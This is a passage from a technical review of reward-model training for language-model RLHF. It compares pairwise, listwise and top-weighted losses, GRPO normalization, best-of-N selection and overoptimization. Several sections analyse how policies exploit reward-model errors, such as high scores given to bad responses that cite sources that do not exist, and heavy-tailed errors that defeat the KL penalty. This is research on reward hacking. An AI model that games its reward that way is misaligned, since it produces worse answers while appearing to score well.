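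The example treats the responses as unrelated, so promoting one does not directly promote another. If the network represents the best and mediocre responses similarly, promoting the mediocre one also promotes the best, and the delay can disappear. When the two are extremely similar, the policy may even need the mediocre response's reward to reach the best one. A competent essay and an excellent one probably have much in common, so stalling as severe as in the example may be uncommon in practice.

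The paper also tested a version of the idea on Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two checkable instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Under the stricter scheme, the policy learned both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both and the stricter scheme failed. Removing rewards for mediocre responses can therefore help or hurt when good responses are rare.

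### What the proofs leave out

The lower bound on training time applies to general language models, but the theorems that compare reward models assume policies with a separate logit for each response. The theory of beneficial errors assumes a single prompt and linear softmax policies, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. A real policy shares its weights across prompts, so what it learns from a prompt with widely spread scores may help on one where the scores are close together.

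Both theories also assume exact gradients, which account for every possible response at each step, while real training uses only a few samples. If a reward model singles out one excellent response, the policy can't learn from that preference until it samples the response. Simulations with sampled gradients showed the same stalling on mediocre responses, so that result doesn't depend on exact gradients.

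With exact gradients, a developer could fix uniform flatness by multiplying every score by 1,000. Razin and colleagues warn that this would also amplify the noise in sampled gradients. In their preliminary tests it did not change the results, perhaps partly because they used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a uniform change in scale. Flatness that varies from prompt to prompt is harder to remove by multiplying every score by the same number.

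### How much group normalization removes

GRPO goes further than Adam because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a uniform change of scale separately for each prompt. This is a serious objection to the main experiment. The flattened version of ArmoRM differs from the original only by a constant factor on half the prompts, so GRPO would give the two models nearly identical advantages. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation.

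*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses per prompt, GRPO keeps just the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the reward model contributes only their order. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that discarding the size of the gap can change the direction of learning as well as its speed. For three equally likely responses with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary gradient raises the logit of the middle response almost three-quarters as much as that of the best. With GRPO and groups of two, the middle response wins as often as it loses, so its average push is zero.

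Normalization gives no training signal when every response in a group has the same score. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. This is common with right-or-wrong rewards, when a policy solves a problem every time or never.

If the scores in a group differ only slightly, GRPO amplifies the noise in them. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. When the real differences in quality within a group have a standard deviation of 1, errors make up about 1% of the variance in the scores. When the real differences shrink to 0.1, errors make up half of it, and GRPO still scales the scores up to the usual size by dividing by their standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in the normalized gradient that is inversely proportional to score variance. *Jointly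 Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, as reward-model scores typically are, and made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. Low variance therefore still does harm under GRPO, because it makes updates less reliable, though not smaller.

There is a case for keeping the division by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), which analyzes right-or-wrong rewards, interprets it as a step size that adapts to each prompt. Developers differ on whether to keep it, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats these three popular algorithms as differing along a single axis, how they handle the standard deviation. How much the size of a score gap matters therefore depends partly on the algorithm that uses the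 scores.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with the public reward models. On Pythia-1B, training with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the true reward by 0.131, while training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 0.067. Both reward models were 70.0% accurate on the policy's responses, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher score variance. Some property other than accuracy or score variance must explain the difference, perhaps which responses each model got wrong.

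Another option is to raise the variance deliberately. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the scores within each group while preserving their order and average. But targeting variance alone is risky because, within a fixed range, it is highest when half the scores are at each end, which would erase the differences among the best responses.

The gaps between scores may not measure quality alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between two scores. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, the fitted gap is 0.2, whether they all see a slight difference or two camps hold strong, opposite views. If 95% prefer it, the gap is 2.9. With two responses per group, GRPO would compute the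 same advantages for both gaps, while RLOO's advantages would be almost 15 times as large for the second.

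## How much policy optimization depends on the highest-scored responses

Once a policy has moved far enough from its starting point, optimization relies mainly on the top of the ranking, as critics of pairwise training assume. At shorter distances, the rest of the ranking still matters a good deal. A response can also reach the top of the ranking by mistake.

### Where best-of-N finds its winner

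Let a response's quantile u be the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score below it, so the top 1% begins at u = 0.99. The quantile of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-N has a quantile below u only if all N responses do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

N u^(N−1)

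The chance that the winner comes from the top share t is therefore 1 − (1 − t)^N.

| N | KL divergence | Winner from top half | From top tenth | From top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 94% | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | >99.9% | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | >99.9% | 99.9% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this density to write the winner's average true reward as

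V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

where Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at quantile u. If Q rises all the way to u = 1, a larger N never hurts, and V can fall only if Q turns down somewhere. They also show that the top of the curve is almost invisible at small N. However badly a reward model treats the top 1%, the effect on best-of-4 is at most 4% of the range of true rewards.

### The weighting in KL-penalized training

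KL-penalized training has a similar formula. Its exact solution, given earlier in words, weights responses exponentially by their scores:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective, which gives, for any policy π,

average score − β × KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

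The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses gets (1 − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−10)), or 63%, of the weight. The KL divergence is then 1.30, about the same as for best-of-9 sampling, which picks a response from the top tenth 61% of the time.

The weight on the very highest-scored responses depends more on how the scores are distributed. At the same KL divergence, the top 1% gets about 10% of the weight if scores are uniform but 24% if they follow a bell curve, because a bell curve has outliers and exponential weighting increases their weight the most. Best-of-9 takes 9% of its winners from the top 1% under either distribution, since it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

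### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use the exponential solution to work out which errors matter most. Their Theorem 1 assumes that

- the true rewards of the starting model's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so a response's true reward equals its chance of beating a random response
- the score is a fixed function f of the true reward, so equally good responses always get the same score
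- the scores are also uniform between 0 and 1

The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the optimized policy's average true reward, which is also its win rate against the starting model, is

∫ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response that scores u. This is the best-of-N formula with an exponential weight in place of N u^(N−1).

The researchers evaluated the formula for reward models that reverse the order of the best or worst responses and rank the others correctly. With the top reversed, the win rate could be acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. A model that ranked only the top 10% correctly performed almost as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence, and ranking the top 40% correctly was nearly sufficient overall. They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in ranking high-reward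 responses, and that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning.

The formula supports the first half of this in a precise sense. Reversing the top tenth costs e^(0.9/β) times as much true reward as reversing the bottom tenth, which is about 8,100 times as much at β = 0.1 and 2.5 times as much at β = 1. But both losses can be small. Evaluating the formula at several values of β gives these average true rewards:

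| β | KL divergence | Perfect model | Top tenth reversed | All but top tenth reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.469 | 0.556 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.737 | 0.735 | 0.459 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.595 |
| 0.03 | 2.51 | 0.970 | 0.924 | 0.940 | 0.530 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.510 |

At β = 0.1, reversing the entire top tenth loses only 0.01, because the policy still picks mostly from the top tenth, though in the wrong order. Ranking only the top tenth correctly loses 0.26. The top tenth matters more than everything below it only when the KL divergence exceeds about 2.4, which corresponds to N = 29 in best-of-N. Developers who fine-tune on winning responses typically choose from 10 to 30 or more per prompt, so many of them are below that point, where the ranking of the other nine tenths matters more.

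### High scores and good responses

The weight in the theorem depends on a response's score, not its true reward. When the reversals in *Chasing the Tail* affect only the top of the ranking, this distinction is hard to see because the highest-scored responses are still good.

Suppose instead that a reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses, perhaps because they cite impressive sources that don't exist, and ranks the other 99% perfectly. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%. A model that reverses the top tenth has an accuracy of 99%. The best-of-N formula gives very different results for the two:

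| N | Perfect model | Top tenth reversed | Worst 1% scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A random response averages 0.50, so best-of-64 with the second flawed model is hardly better than not selecting at all.

"Accuracy at the top" can therefore mean telling excellent responses from great ones or keeping bad responses from scoring highly. Heavy optimization depends far more on keeping bad responses out, but the critics mostly focus on telling excellent from great. Ordinary pairwise training does address overrated bad responses, but only if the data compare them with better ones. In this example, about 2% of random pairs would include an overrated response.

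### Guarantees from average error

Pairwise accuracy can still guarantee good results if it is high enough. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, start from the pairwise error ε, the chance that the reward model misorders two random responses from the starting model. (A tie in only one of the two orderings counts as half an error.) They measure success by win rate against the starting model, and compare best-of-N with any target policy a developer might hope to match. The shortfall is at most a constant times

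N × ε × log(1/ε) + coverage term

The coverage term is large if the target relies on responses that the starting model rarely writes, and it shrinks as N grows. The first term arises because best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as before, so it can magnify the average error by a factor of at most N.

They also prove that, with a well-chosen N, best-of-N has a guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method that chooses from the same samples and scores. This result strongly supports the case for pairwise training because it needs no separate assumption that the reward model is accurate on the highest-scored responses.

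However, the guarantee requires very high accuracy. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, keeping the first term below 0.1 at N = 64 requires an error of 0.16%, or 99.8% accuracy. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses, which is too low to guarantee anything even for best-of-4. The factor of N is necessary because all of a model's errors could be among its highest-scored responses, as in the example of the overrated 1%.

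Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached a less favourable verdict on best-of-N using different measures. They measure the reward model's error by its root-mean-square distance from the true reward, and success by average true reward instead of win rate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the regret is

C / N + √N × error

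where C measures how far the target policy departs from the starting model. A larger N finds better candidates but also exploits more of the error. Even with the best N, the regret can be as large as error^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a regret proportional to the error itself. For an error of 0.001 and a small C, that is the difference between about 0.01 and 0.001.

Their alternative method ignores responses that score below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, which limits the influence of any one overrated response. On grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's did not fall.

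The two papers disagree mainly because a win rate limits how much a single response can affect the score. If one response in a thousand is enormously better than the rest, missing it lowers the average reward but barely changes the win rate. Sriraman and Block add that, in the earlier paper's experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated method.

A simpler proposed safeguard is to draw many responses and return a random one from the highest-scored fraction, such as the top tenth. In the example of the overrated 1%, this gives an average true reward of 0.86 however many responses the developer draws. Best-of-N peaks at 0.82 and then falls sharply as the number of responses grows.

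### Noise in the scores

Real reward models are noisy and give different scores to equally good responses, whereas the theorem in *Chasing the Tail* assumes that equally good responses get equal scores. Noise can make the highest-scored responses either less important to policy optimization or much more important.

In the simplest model, true rewards follow a bell curve and the score adds independent bell-curve noise of the same size for every response. Best-of-N then achieves a fixed fraction of a perfect model's gain at every N, and this fraction is the correlation ρ between score and true reward. Pairwise accuracy depends only on ρ too:

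accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A reward model with 75% accuracy has a correlation of 0.71, so it achieves 71% of the possible gain whether N is 4 or 4,000. In this case, it doesn't matter where the errors occur, and a developer needs to know only the average accuracy.

Gui and colleagues show that the benefit of choosing the highest-scored of N responses depends on the noise in the scores. They assume that true rewards are bounded and that the noise is independent of them. If the noise is normally distributed, the average true reward of the chosen response keeps rising towards the maximum as N grows. With Laplace noise, which produces more outliers, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors, it eventually falls back to the average for a random response, because the highest scores then come from large errors and not from quality.

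Even normally distributed noise in a reward model's scores can seriously worsen the results if it is larger for bad responses than for good ones. In simulations with such noise, best-of-N could do worse than picking a response at random, and one reward model that failed still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were rare on real data. The researchers tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found downturns only in code generation. This is reassuring for small N, but we can't infer from it what would happen at N = 1,000.

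Reinforcement learning can average out some noise over many updates. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes noise that randomly flips all the right-or-wrong rewards in a group of responses together. If the probability of a flip is p, the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so flipping 20% of groups leaves the update at 60% of its original size. This result is specific to this kind of error. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that random flips weaken the learning signal and lead to a worse final policy.

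How much wrong training answers hurt also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the policy's most common wrong ones. Qwen models still generalized when almost all the training answers were corrupted, but Llama models tended to earn high training rewards without doing as well on new problems. None of this work tests whether the order among good responses matters, because all correct answers get the same reward.

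### Overoptimization curves

Independent bell-curve noise can't explain why true reward eventually falls. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of every increase in score is real, so true reward should keep rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers found that it rises and then falls. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

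best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was slower. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

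*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

The OpenAI researchers attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length and keep doing so when answers become too long. This supports the claim that errors at high scores cause overoptimization, but not the narrower claim that the problem is a failure to distinguish excellent responses from great ones, because an overlong answer may be bad.

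### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty should limit this damage by keeping the policy near familiar responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose the starting model writes a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 10,000 points above average. If the policy writes it once in a thousand times, the average score rises by 10 points, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can always exploit a more extreme response, so it can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its true reward stays no higher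 than the starting model's.

The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption is doubtful, because real reward models tend to make particular kinds of mistakes on particular kinds of responses.

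They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found little to exploit in the larger model. Using the best such sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 but increase the KL divergence by 13.35, because a language model would almost never write it. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the bad policies it proves exist.

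Best-of-N is safer in one respect, because it can't make any response more than N times as likely. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this limit to prove that best-of-N raises the average score by at most an amount of order (log N)^(1/θ) when the chance of a score exceeding t falls roughly as e^(−t^θ). A distribution with θ = 2 resembles a bell curve, and one with θ below 1 is heavy-tailed. They obtain a similar bound for training by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily.

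These limits apply only to the reward model's score, not to true reward. Under heavy-tailed errors, best-of-N can still lose all its gains in true reward even while its score grows slowly, as the results on noise show. Zhang, Li and their co-authors had to add heavy tails artificially in their main experiments, because common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### How far training actually goes

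Training may not reach the exponential solution. If each step multiplied every response's probability by e^(η × score) and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, t steps would give exactly the solution for β = 1/(ηt). Short training would then resemble a large β, where the ranking of most responses still matters, and long training would resemble a small β.

In practice, policy updates also depend on how often the policy already generates each response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that some reward errors on improbable responses are therefore harmless in a finite training run.

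Many recent training runs omit the explicit KL penalty, so β is zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale systems that train successfully this way. The formula would then put all the probability on the highest-scored response, but in practice training stops before that happens. The OpenAI experiments suggest that removing the penalty is not a large change, because in those experiments the penalty affected the true reward in much the same way as stopping early.

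KL divergence is also only a rough measure of how much a trained policy relies on the highest-scored responses. The exponential solution gets the highest possible average score for its KL divergence, but reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that raise the KL divergence without affecting the score. So a trained policy at a KL divergence of 2.4 is probably less concentrated on the highest-scored responses than the theorem's table implies.

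The preference data limit how far it is worth going. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a procedure that comes close to this limit. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so doubling the useful distance takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons.

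The experiment testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The result for each smaller model was the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this result. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the experiment supports slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. It also used only best-of-N and reweighted samples, not a trained policy.

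### What would settle the question

The most direct test would train the same policy on several reward models that have equal pairwise accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Researchers could treat an accurate scorer as the true reward and make flawed copies of it. One copy would confuse excellent responses with great ones, another would misorder the middle of the ranking, and a third would give high scores to a few bad responses. Measuring true reward at several distances from the starting policy would show when each kind of error matters. *Chasing the Tail* makes part of this comparison by formula, but its training runs compare rubrics and don't control where the errors fall.

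Researchers would also need to measure Q(u), the average true reward at each score quantile, for reward models in use. If Q keeps rising through the highest scores, a top-weighted loss has little to fix. If Q flattens among good responses, the critics are right that reward models fail to separate them. If Q falls at the top because bad responses are getting high scores, the priority is to find those responses and include them in the comparisons.

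These measurements should use fresh responses as training proceeds, because a response that was once in the top tenth may become an ordinary one.

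## Whether listwise and top-weighted losses have worked better in experiments

Experiments so far show no consistent advantage for listwise or top-weighted losses. When researchers change only the loss and keep the data the same, the differences are mostly small, or which loss does better depends on the task. The clearest gains come from studies that also changed which responses the model compared.

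### Reward models trained on lists

One encouraging result for listwise training comes from dialogue systems. In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained assistants to handle requests such as booking a hotel or a train, using MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of about 10,000 conversations. Their reward model learned to rank whole conversations by an automatic score that combines how often the assistant completes the task with how fluent its replies are. They then trained the assistant to imitate recorded replies, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.

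| Reward model | Conversations per loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.78 |
| Pairwise loss | 2 | 104.78 |
| ListNet version | 3 | 106.27 |
| ListMLE version | 5 | 106.40 |

The three results with a reward model are averages over five runs. Adding a pairwise reward model raised the score by 7.0 points, and listwise training added about 1.5 more. That second gain may come from using more conversations in each update rather than from the form of the loss. A fairer baseline would have averaged the pairwise loss over all the pairs in the same three or five conversations, as InstructGPT's developers did with their rankings.

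The result doesn't support top weighting either. In the ListNet version, Feng and colleagues turned scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the total, without taking exponentials first. This removes ListNet's usual emphasis on the top of the list. For example, if three conversations score 110, 90 and 70, swapping the model's scores for the bottom two raises the loss by 25% more than swapping the top two does.

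Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) made a better-controlled comparison in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LiRE, builds ranked lists of short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, using binary search to place each new clip. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons. LiRE normally breaks the lists into pairs and trains on those, but the researchers also tried a ListNet loss on ten clips at a time. They then used the learned rewards to train policies from recorded behaviour. The table gives average success rates over six runs, in percent.

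| Task | Pairwise, 500 labels | Listwise, 500 labels | Pairwise, 1,000 labels | Listwise, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 67.2 | 53.1 | 83.1 | 55.7 |
| Box close | 51.5 | 55.1 | 89.1 | 68.1 |
| Dial turn | 79.1 | 63.9 | 76.9 | 68.2 |
| Sweep | 77.5 | 99.5 | 75.9 | 99.1 |
| Button press over a wall | 79.1 | 17.7 | 81.5 | 23.9 |
| Sweep into a hole | 49.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
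| Drawer open | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Lever pull | 95.7 | 84.5 | 99.5 | 83.8 |
| Mean | 74.8 | 67.0 | 82.9 | 70.1 |

The pairwise loss did better on five of the eight tasks with 500 labels and on six with 1,000. But its lead in the average with 500 labels comes almost entirely from one task, the button behind a wall. Without that task, the averages are 74.2% for pairwise and 74.0% for listwise. With 1,000 labels, pairwise still leads by 83.1% to 76.7%.

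The wall task is also odd, because a policy trained on the true reward succeeded only 56% of the time. The pairwise reward model's 79% success rate therefore can't be explained by its matching the true reward more closely. It seems to have produced rewards that were easier to learn from, as the third position would lead one to expect.

Choi and colleagues describe pairwise training as more stable, but its results varied more between runs than the listwise results on six of the eight tasks with 500 labels. The listwise loss was also at a disadvantage because ListNet needs numerical labels, and the researchers had only ranks, which are enough for the pairwise loss. They therefore assigned evenly spaced scores for ListNet. If the listwise version also used LiRE's usual way of turning scores into probabilities, which omits the exponential, it put more weight on the bottom of the list than on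 the top. With ten evenly spaced scores, swapping the bottom two would raise the loss 6.6 times as much as swapping the top two.

Other changes to LiRE had larger effects than the choice between pairwise and listwise training. The next table shows averages over the eight tasks with 500 labels, all using a pairwise loss. "Exponential" is the Bradley-Terry model. In the "linear" version, a clip with a score of 3 beats a clip with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four.

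| Training comparisons | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| Pairs from ranked lists | 45.9 | 74.8 |

With the linear version, organizing the same number of comparisons into ranked lists raised success by 21 points. Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to the information about relative strength in the lists. If A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C is probably larger than A's lead over B or B's lead over C.

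Much of the linear version's apparent advantage came from short training. The researchers normally trained the reward model for 300 passes through the data. With 5,000 passes, the score with the Bradley-Terry loss on ranked lists rose from 45.9% to 74.6%, almost the same as the linear version's after 300. The linear version still led after the longer training, at 81.0%, but by much less. If losses are compared at only one training length, a loss that trains the reward model faster can therefore appear to produce a better one.

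Katkuri and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss most carefully. They had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the arm had progressed with a task. They fitted one version of the reward model to the full rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, and the other to the same rankings split into pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both versions received four rankings in each round of training, and the arm learned from the resulting rewards by reinforcement learning. The table shows the final success rates over five runs, with standard errors.

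| Task | Loss | 3 images | 4 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Plackett-Luce | 74 ± 11 | 86 ± 4 | 81 ± 10 |
| | Pairwise | 83 ± 3 | 84 ± 9 | 89 ± 7 |
| Close a door | Plackett-Luce | 40 ± 16 | 48 ± 19 | 54 ± 13 |
| | Pairwise | 44 ± 19 | 52 ± 16 | 47 ± 22 |
| Press a button | Plackett-Luce | 22 ± 6 | 41 ± 18 | 26 ± 6 |
| | Pairwise | 36 ± 13 | 45 ± 8 | 7 ± 4 |

The pairwise loss had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, and its overall mean was 54%, compared with 52% for Plackett-Luce. Plackett-Luce had one notable success, in the button-pressing comparison with five images, but the p-value there rose from 0.045 to 0.405 after correction for multiple tests.

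The experiment could have missed even a large effect. In the door-closing task with five images, the reported p-value implies that the two losses would have had to differ by about 85 percentage points to reach significance. The results rule out a dramatic and reliable advantage for Plackett-Luce on these tasks, but it could still have a useful one.

Longer rankings brought no clear benefit either. Four rankings of five images contain 40 pairs, but training on just four separate pairs per round gave success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks. With the true reward, the rates were 86%, 100% and 88%, so the door and button policies could have done much better. Something other than the choice between these two losses was limiting them.

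None of these three studies tested a strongly top-weighted loss on a reward model. Plackett-Luce training, or ListMLE, gives slightly more weight to the bottom of the list, so the studies leave the critics' main proposal largely untested.

### A selector trained with LambdaRank

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) uses LambdaRank, a top-weighted loss, to train a small set of decision trees to choose among sampled answers. This method, RISC, replaces the majority vote in self-consistency, which samples many answers to a question and returns the most common one. Majority voting fails when the correct answer is among the samples but isn't the most common.

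LambdaRank suits this problem well. If only one of the distinct answers is correct, LambdaRank's NDCG weighting gives about 31 times as much weight to moving that answer from second place to first as to moving it from tenth to ninth.

With answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RISC was more accurate than majority voting on two question-answering datasets and one mathematics dataset. The average relative improvement was 5.6% with five samples and 6.1% with 99. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, RISC with 18 samples beat majority voting with 99.

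But the four baselines were majority voting and three methods based on confidence or the model's internal states. None was the same selector trained with a pairwise or pointwise loss, so the improvement could come from the information given to the selector rather than from its loss. RISC uses five features of each answer, including its length, its popularity relative to the leading answer, and how much the chains of reasoning behind it have in common. On the mathematics dataset, removing two of these features lowered accuracy by 5.7%, which is more than RISC's advantage over majority voting at any reported sample size.

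RISC also differs from a standard reward model, which scores each response alone, because several of RISC's features describe an answer in relation to all the others. The experiment is good evidence that learning to select answers works, but it can't show that LambdaRank would improve a reward model whose only input is the prompt and one response.

### Losses applied directly to the policy

Much of the language-model research on ranking losses skips the reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the usual pairwise loss to the policy itself through an implicit score for each response,

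s(y) = β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is the policy being trained and π₀ the starting model. Liu and colleagues, with LiPO, and Zhao and colleagues, with *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, replaced the pairwise loss with top-weighted losses on longer lists, and both reported better results than DPO.

These results are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a loss could help train a policy but not a reward model, or the reverse. A reward model can change its score for one response without generating text, but a policy's probabilities have to add up to one over all possible responses, so a loss that raises some lowers others, including those of responses that are not in the data. In reinforcement learning, a reward model also has to score new responses throughout training, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set.

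The implicit score creates another difference, because it measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. Training can therefore put the implicit scores in the right order while the policy remains more likely to write the worse response. Suppose two answers are each 200 tokens long, and the starting model gives the better one a log-probability that is lower by 0.1 per token. The worse answer then starts out e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable. With β at 0.1, training that shifts the log-ratio by 15 in favour of the better answer reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.20. The implicit scores now rank the better answer higher, but the policy is still 148 times as likely to write the worse one.

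Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that this happens routinely. They measured how often a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Various openly available models, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, scored below 60% on most common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, four such models scored 53% or 54% after an adjustment for length and 40% to 42% without it. The unadjusted figures are lower partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability.

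Chen and colleagues prove that even a mild ranking error in the starting model can be almost impossible for DPO to correct, and they found that training rarely reversed a wrong order in practice. They also work out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of people prefer the better response, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the worse one by

( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, this factor is about 3.5 billion when 90% of people agree, but only 2.7 when 52.5% do. Perfect training would therefore correct most of the starting model's mistakes on pairs where people largely agree, but leave many pairs where they are closely divided in the starting model's order. With the length adjustment, the four models' median accuracy on AlpacaFarm under perfect training, over a range of β values, was between 73% and 98%, far above what actual training achieved.

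This formula also applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so an accurate reward model would not remove the limit on close calls. LiPO's loss uses the same implicit score as DPO, so it too ranks responses by how much their probabilities change. Giving more weight to the best responses may increase their probabilities more, but it does not directly optimize the order of the final probabilities.

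Poor ranking by a policy is different from poor ranking by a reward model, and it doesn't always mean the policy is bad. Chen and colleagues found that a policy's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from its starting point.

### A cross-lingual test of LambdaLoss

*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from a top-weighted loss. It addresses models that give weak answers to non-English prompts or answer them in English. For each prompt, the researchers ranked a good answer in the prompt's language first, followed by a good answer in English, a weak answer in the prompt's language and a weak answer in English. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these lists. Their method, CRPO, combines a LambdaLoss objective with imitation of the best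 response. The data came from 3,000 prompts, translated into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali.

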